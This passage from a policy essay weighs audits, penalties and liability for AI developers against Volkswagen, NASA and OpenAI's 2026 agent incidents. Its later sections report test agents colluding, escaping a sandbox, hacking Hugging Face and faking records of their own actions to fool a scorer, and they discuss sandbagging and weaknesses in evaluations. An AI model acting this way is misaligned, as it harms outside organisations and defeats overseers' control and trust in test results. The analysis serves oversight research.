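The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants, mainly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped.

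The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions appear to have come from the worst polluters. The regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

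Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would be a weak incentive, because an auditor that needs plants to rehire it still gains from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. Some had good reasons, but there are signs that especially dirty plants avoided the audits, so even a compulsory audit needs someone to enforce it.

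An AI regulator could copy some of these rules more easily than others. Paying for accuracy would be hard because two AI evaluators may use different tests and disagree about what counts as dangerous, whereas two technicians can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. A regulator could still assign the evaluator or pay the fee, although random assignment means less when only a handful of organisations are qualified. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier developer certainly would.

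Philanthropists and developers currently pay for most AI assessments. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and an industry levy as alternatives, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study. They also note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. An AI assessor that hopes to sell a developer other services would have a similar reason to be lenient.

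Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. This would stop an assessor from depending on any one client. But if the companies also controlled the fund, they could still favor assessors who were lenient with all of them, so someone outside the industry should decide who gets the money.

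### Volkswagen's clean diesels

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who helped their clients cheat, the testers Volkswagen deceived had no part in the fraud. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want. They instead used software that recognised the official laboratory test, which followed a published procedure. The cars met the limits during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

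The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed the gap by paying a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, in ordinary driving. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team fitted portable equipment to the cars and drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides that the American standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The journalist Jack Ewing told Knowledge at Wharton that the team had a $70,000 grant, and that no regulator on either side of the Atlantic had noticed the problem in almost ten years.

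The university team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission or knowledge, so the company could not prepare them. But the team had no power to demand internal records, and its measurements could not show why the cars polluted so much. After the results came out in 2014, American regulators spent more than 18 months asking increasingly specific questions and testing cars themselves. Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. The company later agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, to using false statements to import the cars, and to obstructing justice by destroying documents.

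In January 2017 Volkswagen accepted a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, $1.5 billion in civil penalties and at least three years under an independent monitor. It also had to test its cars on the road with the type of equipment that had been used to catch it. Euronews (2025) put Volkswagen's total bill for fines and compensation at more than €33 billion. Soon after the scandal broke, an article on the sociology website The Society Pages said it was quite possible that the people responsible would escape criminal trial. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers, who could still appeal.

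Penalties on this scale came too late to prevent the fraud. Suppose the cheating was worth €3 billion to Volkswagen and its managers had foreseen the whole €33 billion bill. They would still have gone ahead if they thought the chance of exposure was below about 9 percent. That estimate would have looked reasonable after several years in which no regulator noticed. A larger fine might have changed the calculation, but routine road tests would have done so far more cheaply by making exposure likely.

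Some writers explain Volkswagen's fraud as normalization of deviance. According to The Society Pages, Paul Kedrosky used Vaughan's work in the *New Yorker* to suggest that the device may have grown out of accumulated fudging, without any one person choosing to cheat. Jerry Useem drew on the same idea in *The Atlantic* (Longreads, *Volkswagen and the Normalization of Deviance*, 2016). Volkswagen's leaders also blamed a "chain of mistakes" and a company culture that tolerated rule-breaking (Cottrell and Dahl, *VW releases internal probe findings*, 2015).

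The criminal case fits badly with the explanation that Volkswagen's culture was to blame. According to the Department of Justice, staff argued about the project at a meeting, and the head of engine development then authorised it knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. When engineers explained the software to two senior colleagues in 2012, both encouraged further concealment. The department's claims about these individuals were accusations at the time, but Volkswagen itself agreed to plead guilty. Blaming the culture also suited the company's leaders, because it spread the responsibility.

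Culture could still explain why so many people went along with the fraud for so long. An engineer who joined in its seventh year may have seen the software as simply how Volkswagen sold diesels in America. The staff who lied to regulators, however, knew that outsiders would not see it that way. A reviewer's naive questions might have unsettled the booster group at NASA, but Volkswagen's staff would have had an answer prepared.

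### What AI evaluators may see and publish

Nobody has shown that a frontier developer rigged an outside evaluation the way Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that developers have had the opportunity to use most of the tactics in the table.

Outside evaluators have often lacked the information they needed to interpret their own results. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. METR also had limited access to information that was important for understanding the results. Both weaknesses would help a developer that wanted to hide a dangerous ability, although nothing suggests that OpenAI had this motive.

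In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators also had little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. Some companies changed a model during the evaluation, which made earlier results invalid, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their computers were overloaded. Such changes are ordinary in a busy service, but evaluators had few ways to check which version they were testing. A company could therefore have substituted a safer version and, if questioned, attributed the change to routine maintenance.

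Evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer. Regulators and the public rarely saw what these contracts allowed an evaluator to examine or publish. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed with its account. Under these contracts, even evaluators who are free to publish need the developer's goodwill to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may put implicit pressure on them to avoid damaging findings.

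The embedded assessments that began in late 2026 give outsiders more access, but they may also give the developer some control over the reviewer's own records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements that could restrict copies taken off site and set rules for storing, reviewing or deleting evaluators' notes. It warns that too much control by the developer could undermine the reviewer's independence. It also suggests making evaluators rotate between reviews or wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, as nuclear and banking supervisors must. An assessor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient even if someone else pays for the review.

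A review can fail because its scope is too narrow, even when the law requires it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A developer that wanted to hide a risk would welcome such a system, because it could point to a genuine audit that had never examined that risk.

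Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access. A reviewer with deep access could leak trade secrets or become a target for thieves who want the model. A full report might teach criminals how to misuse the model, and published test questions could end up in training data and make the next evaluation unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise, but it describes them as a complement to developers' own assessments, for use "where appropriate". That leaves the developer to decide when a review is appropriate, and a company with something to hide has a strong reason to keep that decision for itself.

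Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but think this doesn't come close to explaining how little companies disclose. A reviewer can often protect a company's secrets without letting the company decide what the public is told. METR, for example, read an unredacted version of one safety document and then told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. If contracts followed that principle, the developer would have to justify each omission.

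An outside reviewer can't examine a record without knowing that it exists. California claims that OpenAI withheld incident records even from the state, which has far more power to demand them than an invited assessor does.

### When lying costs more than the truth

Suppose a calculating developer would lose a $200 million release if it told the reviewer about a danger. If it hides the danger and the reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding out, it keeps $180 million on average. If being caught costs it nothing beyond the release, it does better by hiding the danger whenever the chance of discovery is below 100 percent.

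A penalty for lying would have to exceed $1.8 billion to change this decision. If the reviewer could demand records and question staff, and this raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty above $200 million would be enough. Better access therefore makes a realistic penalty effective. Access also has to be compulsory, because a developer that faces a large penalty for lying to an invited reviewer can withdraw the invitation.

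The penalty should apply to deceiving the reviewer, and a developer that promptly reports a danger should be exempt. Otherwise, developers would have more reason to hide dangers. Leaders who arrange not to know about a danger may be able to answer every question truthfully, so the law would also have to require certain tests and records and make a named executive responsible for their completeness.

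Outside review will therefore stop a calculating developer only if the reviewer has compulsory access, the developer faces heavy penalties for lying, and someone can hold back the release during the review. Current arrangements for AI mostly lack these features, and regulators have not yet settled some basic questions. In June 2026 the European Commission was still seeking advice on how much independence to require of outside evaluators (*Call for participants*, 2026).

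Voluntary review is still useful for a developer that wants to know about its own mistakes, including one whose staff have stopped noticing a danger. It can also make later deception riskier, because if a company gives an assessor a specific written statement about its tests, an investigator can compare that statement with the internal records. Customers and insurers can also learn from a refusal, provided they can see which companies turned reviewers away and what terms the other companies demanded.

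Outsiders can also test a public model without an invitation, much as the university team drove Volkswagen's cars. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who have to break a company's terms of use to do this in good faith. A developer will find it hard to prepare for such tests if the researchers look like ordinary customers. But outsiders cannot test a model this way if the developer uses it only internally.

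## Why penalties fail when the developer does not see the risk

A large enough penalty can change the plans of a developer that deceives a reviewer, because the developer knows what it has to hide. But if a developer's staff no longer see a danger, they expect neither an accident nor a lawsuit, so a larger penalty will do little to deter the developer.

### One penalty, two estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of disaster on a shuttle flight at 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

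A hypothetical developer faces a risk of this kind each time it releases a model. An accident would cost it $10 billion in damages and fines, and a $5 million precaution would remove the risk. If the developer believes the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, it expects to lose $100 million and buys the precaution. If it believes the chance is 1 in 100,000, it expects to lose $100,000 and doesn't. The penalty would then have to rise fifty-fold, to $500 billion, before the precaution looked worth buying. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay that much, so no penalty would persuade it.

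With $10 billion at stake, the decision changes at an estimate of 1 in 2,000. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail, some above that figure and some below it. The table applies the invented costs to each estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated chance of failure | Expected loss from a $10 billion penalty | Buys the $5 million precaution? | Penalty needed to justify it |
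|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | $100 million to $200 million | Yes | $250 million to $500 million |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | $33 million | Yes | $1.5 billion |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | No | $50 billion |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | No | $500 billion |

Real managers seldom calculate this neatly. Some research suggests that they pay more attention to the size of a possible loss than to its probability, so a very large penalty might worry them even when an accident seems unlikely. But they would still have to connect the penalty with a particular weakness. *The Challenger Accident*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, says that engineers and managers there had studied the booster joints and concluded that they were not hazardous. The account draws partly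 on interviews after the accident, when these people had reason to defend themselves, but also on documents from before it.

The example also assumes the low estimate was sincere. Feynman left open whether NASA's managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for themselves or for outsiders. A manager who told Congress 1 in 100,000 but privately believed 1 in 100 would have had good reason to fear a $10 billion penalty.

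### What 24 safe flights could prove

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and officials treated those flights as evidence that they could accept the same risk again.

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 might hold it as firmly as if it came from a record of one loss and 99 safe flights. Statisticians write this starting belief as a Beta(1,99) distribution, whose average is 1/(1 + 99). Each safe flight adds one to the second number, so 24 safe flights give Beta(1,123) and lower the estimate only to 1 in 124. The expected loss is still about $81 million, so the precaution is still well worth its cost. Lowering the estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would take 99,900 safe flights in a row.

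The record of safe flights was also unsurprising, because if the true chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, all of the first 24 flights would return safely about 79 percent of the time.

An estimate of 1 in 100 was already optimistic. Feynman reports that Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people, and said that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

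The calculation also favors a low estimate of the risk, because it counts every shuttle that came back as a complete success, including the seven with damaged O-rings. Someone who took that damage as a warning might have estimated the risk at more than 1 in 100.

### How punishment can make matters worse

A penalty that fails to deter may still do harm. Vaughan worries that fines add to competitive pressure, and cites research showing that when top managers respond to competition by setting more demanding targets, their subordinates come under pressure to break rules. A company that cuts staff but keeps its targets unchanged puts the same pressure on everyone who remains.

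Vaughan offers no direct evidence that a fine has led to later violations. The closest parallel is NASA's budget cuts. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), "when pressed for cost reduction, NASA attacked its own safety system." A fine could push a developer that is short of cash into similar cuts, but one with large reserves could pay without cutting anything. Vaughan would have regulators require top managers to match their goals to their resources, which would also limit the damage from a fine.

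Punishing individuals creates a different problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that investigators often fix the technical fault, replace or retrain the person responsible, and then make another mistake, "the belief that the problem is solved". Vaughan saw how strong this habit is when she spoke to administrators at NASA headquarters after the Columbia accident. Two of them had noticed that in each disaster one engineer had tried hard to prevent it but backed down when managers resisted. They asked her why replacing those engineers was not the solution. The replacements would have faced the same managers, and NASA would have lost two people who had seen the danger.

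Penalties can also discourage staff from recording the warnings that would correct a mistaken estimate. If a tester writes that a model might cause serious harm and the developer releases it anyway, a victim's lawyer can use the note as evidence of negligence. If victims with a $1 billion claim would win 20 percent of the time without the note and 60 percent with it, the note adds $400 million to the developer's expected liability if an accident happens. A cautious company lawyer might tell staff to raise such worries only by telephone, or advise against a study whose results the company might not want to act on.

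Aviation provides some evidence that the threat of punishment discourages reporting. While the FAA promised not to punish airlines that reported their near misses, it recorded an average of 1,620 a year. In 1972, when the promise expired, it recorded 231, according to *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, an article in a policy journal. The actual number of near misses is unlikely to have fallen 86 percent in a year, so most of the drop was probably in reporting.

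The FAA had trouble again when it set up a broader reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it, and the FAA ran it for about a year without result before NASA took over (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). One article Eisenbraun quotes compared pilots to citizens reluctant to work with "the cops who might punish them". Pilots also distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near misses.

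This is fairly good evidence that people report less to an authority that can punish them. It is weaker evidence about lawsuits, because the FAA enforces regulations and does not award damages. A count of reports also cannot show whether airlines stopped looking for hazards or only stopped telling the FAA about them. Lawsuits can encourage some kinds of record-keeping, since a company accused of negligence needs documents to prove it was careful.

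The argument also has a tension, because staff who are sure that a model is safe have little reason to worry about how a court might read their notes. To someone who puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000, the extra $400 million is an expected loss of only $4,000. Fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to silence people who still have doubts, whom a company most needs to hear from when it is starting to normalise a danger.

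### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) traces the accident to a large piece of insulating foam that came off the external tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at around 500 miles per hour. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered through the damaged area and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

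The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to cause a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam may have come loose on every mission, and that NASA regarded the damage it did to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as a routine maintenance matter. In October 2002 an unusually large piece hit part of a booster. Managers gave this incident a lower status than they had given earlier ones of the same type. They set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, and later moved that deadline to after Columbia's flight.

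Cameras recorded the foam hitting Columbia, and worried engineers asked for satellite images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers refused. They had decided, without adequate data, that the damage would need repair after landing but did not threaten the crew. They told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images but did not explain how. Days after the accident, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." He held up a piece and discounted it as a probable cause.

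The foam is a purer case of normalization than the O-rings. Some of the booster engineers had written increasingly anxious memos about the O-rings, but the board found nothing similar about foam. There is little sign that anyone weighed the danger to the crew against the schedule before the launch, so a penalty for an accident would have had almost no decision to influence. It might have mattered during the flight, when engineers were openly worried. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, wanted to avoid delaying the next launch, which she was also due to help manage.

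Feynman compared NASA's reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, and NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. Feynman is still right that past success is weak evidence of safety. But the board's objection matters for deterrence, because people who do not see a risk will not worry about the penalty for the harm it could cause.

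NASA had 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents to deal with the causes of the first. It grounded the shuttle for 32 months, transferred or retired the managers responsible for the launch decision, and appointed new directors at three of its centres. It also brought astronauts into management and set up systems to track anomalies over time. Yet the board that investigated Columbia found that schedule pressure and inadequate concern about unexpected behaviour had returned, and that safety staff were again failing to speak up. When investigators asked for data on trends, NASA took surprisingly long to produce them.

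Some of the reforms may even have made the foam easier to ignore. NASA had introduced the label "in-family" for anomalies that resembled earlier ones, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar problems. Foam strikes were given this label and therefore got less attention. The many changes since Challenger also encouraged people to believe the system must now be safe.

Supporters of deterrence could reply that nobody had tried it. *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that NASA's contract gave it no power to fine Thiokol. NASA could have cut the company's fee by $10 million if it established that the joint did not meet the specification. Thiokol voluntarily accepted a $10 million cut on condition that NASA did not formally find it responsible or liable. NASA officials told GAO that they had concluded Thiokol was culpable,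 but the contract did not have to include this conclusion, a small example of liability keeping an unwelcome finding out of a formal record.

Even after the reduction, the maximum fee available to Thiokol rose from $84.4 million to about $86 million because the company had more work to do. Thiokol agreed to carry out about $505 million of redesign and recovery work without a fee, although NASA paid the costs. The company also had to pay 60 percent of a settlement with four of the astronauts' families, with each family receiving at least $750,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*.

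A $10 million penalty would have been far too small to deter anyone. Even at the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100, it would have added an expected cost of only $100,000 to each launch. The response to Challenger was mainly reform, so the Columbia accident is evidence against weak reform but offers little evidence about severe penalties. It is not a fair test of thorough reform either, because NASA never gave its new safety office the authority that the presidential commission had recommended. Columbia does show that dangerous habits can outlast the people who began them, especially when the pressure on money and time continues.

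Much of that pressure came from the White House and Congress, and a fine on NASA or Thiokol would hardly have affected either. A large judgment against a commercial developer, by contrast, reduces the value of the company, and its owners can replace the executives who set the schedule.

### What liability can still do

Executives can worry about accidents in general even if nobody has told them about a particular danger. If they believe that about one release in 100 leads to a $10 billion judgment, they will expect a team that finds and removes half of the risk to save the company an average of $50 million per release. They may therefore hire people to look for problems that the model's developers have stopped seeing. Liability can work this way where accidents are common enough, at the company or at its competitors, to keep the executives' estimate realistic. But if they wrongly think the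 chance is 1 in 100,000, they will expect the same team to save only $50,000 per release and may decide not to pay for it.

An insurance premium can correct for the mistake more directly. If the insurer puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100, it will charge at least $100 million to cover a $10 billion loss. A developer that still considers an accident almost impossible has to pay that premium, and will buy the $5 million precaution if doing so lowers the premium by more than $5 million.

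Insurance would have to be compulsory, since a developer that believes the odds are 1 in 100,000 would value the cover at only $100,000. The insurer also needs a sound basis for its estimate. Ullian could count failures among nearly 2,900 rockets, but no insurer has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. An insurer might rely on the developer's information and so adopt its optimism, or lower prices after a few quiet years to keep customers. Insurance is the best of these replies in principle, but how well it works depends on how much the insurer knows about the risk independently of the developer.

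Under strict liability, the developer pays even for harm it did not foresee. This reduces its incentive to avoid putting warnings in writing, because it owes compensation whether or not a written warning exists, although one could still expose it to punitive damages. But a developer that does not expect an accident also does not expect to owe compensation.

Under strict liability, a developer can still learn from experience. If its model causes small accidents every month, the payments will soon show that its risk estimate was too low. It learns much less from a rare disaster. Suppose a manager is as sure that the risk is 1 in 100,000 as if he had seen one loss and 99,999 safe flights. After 24 more safe flights and then a loss, the calculation used earlier raises his estimate only to about 1 in 50,000. The expected cost of a $10 billion penalty is then $200,000, so he still declines the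 $5 million precaution. Most people would abandon such a confident belief after a disaster instead of adjusting it by a formula, but that would be too late to prevent the disaster.

Regulators can avoid part of the problem by penalizing developers for skipping required precautions. A developer that sees no danger in its model may still run a required test if it expects an inspector to check. But someone who sees the danger has to write that requirement. According to Vaughan, the booster group at NASA followed every rule it had, so a fine for breaking them would not have stopped the Challenger launch.

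## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents under both explanations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California's attorney general says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and put growth ahead of safety, which is the amoral calculator explanation. OpenAI's account is closer to normalization of deviance, because it says staff noticed parts of the problem but did not see what it would lead to.

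### Ten weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
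|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents in a software service they shared | OpenAI reports no response at this stage |
| About 26 May | Agents used the service to reach the internet without permission | An internal team noticed an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to the test, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
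| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the weakness |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again by another route | Staff had restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | Staff investigated a new alert and stopped the test |

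Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were looking for ways to cheat, often because they could not complete their tasks honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the computers around them, and that both behaviors became more common during training.

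### Why a failed test matters for a release

OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never intended to release. Fortune (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", though that may only have meant that the model was unreleased. Whether OpenAI planned to release it matters for the calculation explanation, because a company has more to gain by rushing the tests of a future product. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a public product, although OpenAI was testing it without the usual safeguards.

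OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. If a model can cheat on the test or alter the record of what it did, OpenAI may base that decision on a false result. The same behavior could also appear in a released product. The agents that regained administrator control on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, though OpenAI trained the two differently in the final stages.

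OpenAI replies that its products have protections the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them. That is a large improvement, but if customers ran 100 times as many agents on similar tasks, the expected number of attacks would be about the same. The test also harmed another company before OpenAI had released anything, so a review that began at release would have come too late.

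### What METR and Redwood were allowed to ask

OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

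OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

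Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents successfully faked part of the record of their own actions, in what seemed to be small trials.

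The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and described agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They are more certain of the overall scale than of the details of the agents' motives.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used. The investigators disclosed their terms and published findings that embarrassed the company. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared, therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call it independent, since OpenAI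 could censor it and refuse access next time.

The narrow scope is a more serious problem. Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test. They had to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, after staff had let one run continue and restarted the tests. None of the questions covered why staff had made those decisions, so the investigators could learn a great deal about the agents' motives but almost nothing about OpenAI's.

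### California's lawsuit

In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, which is consistent with both explanations. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

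On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. The second is that OpenAI's dangerous testing is a public nuisance, which is conduct that threatens the community at large.

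California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment with too little oversight, and that it "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape in the weeks before. Staff may have made a calculated choice if they ignored the signs, or been hindered by structural secrecy if they missed them. Attorney General Rob Bonta did not make this distinction when he said that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", in a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

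The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. California says OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these claims.

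California wants the court to forbid the practices, make OpenAI remove the danger, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, far too little to influence a large developer. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. How much the penalties deter therefore depends mostly on how the court counts violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

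OpenAI says it has investigated openly, published its findings, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this objection some support, reporting that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But a failure that is common across an industry can still be dangerous, and staff may stop worrying about it partly because it is common.

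### The case for normalization

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff responded to an anomaly much as NASA's booster group had. They found a cause, fixed it and resumed work. The repair addressed the weakness the agents had used, but not their growing habit of looking for weaknesses. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

The warnings were easy to explain away because they came during a hacking test, when staff may assume that an agent attacking a computer is doing the test. NASA's label "in-family" similarly made foam strikes easy to explain away. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem in AI research and says it has corrected the vast majority of the cases it has found. Staff who had seen many such cases would have had good reason to expect to correct the next one too.

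Information also failed to reach the people in charge. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board, but more than a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. If so, this is a clear case of structural secrecy.

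But normalization usually takes longer. NASA's booster group reinterpreted damage over several years, while OpenAI's tests restarted only about six weeks after the first forbidden internet access that staff noticed. OpenAI also hasn't shown that the same people saw each warning and gradually accepted more. Different teams may have handled separate alerts badly, which Kagan and Scholz would call incompetence.

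The 80 incidents could strengthen the case for normalization, but that depends on when OpenAI found them. After July, OpenAI searched millions of old records for signs of bad behaviour. If it found most of the 80 incidents that way, staff could not have become used to them beforehand. If staff had logged 40 of them before July and closed each as harmless, the record would look much more like NASA's. The state would also have to define losing control, since one "incident" at Hugging Face involved about 700 agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate suit by nonprofits, refers to thousands of such events at several companies.

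### The case for calculation

California can point out that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at cyberattacks, removed their protections, and carried on after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. Removing the protections is weak evidence of calculation, because testers have to see what a model does without them to know how dangerous it is. The decision to restart on 7 July is stronger evidence, because by then staff had proof that agents could defeat at least one barrier.

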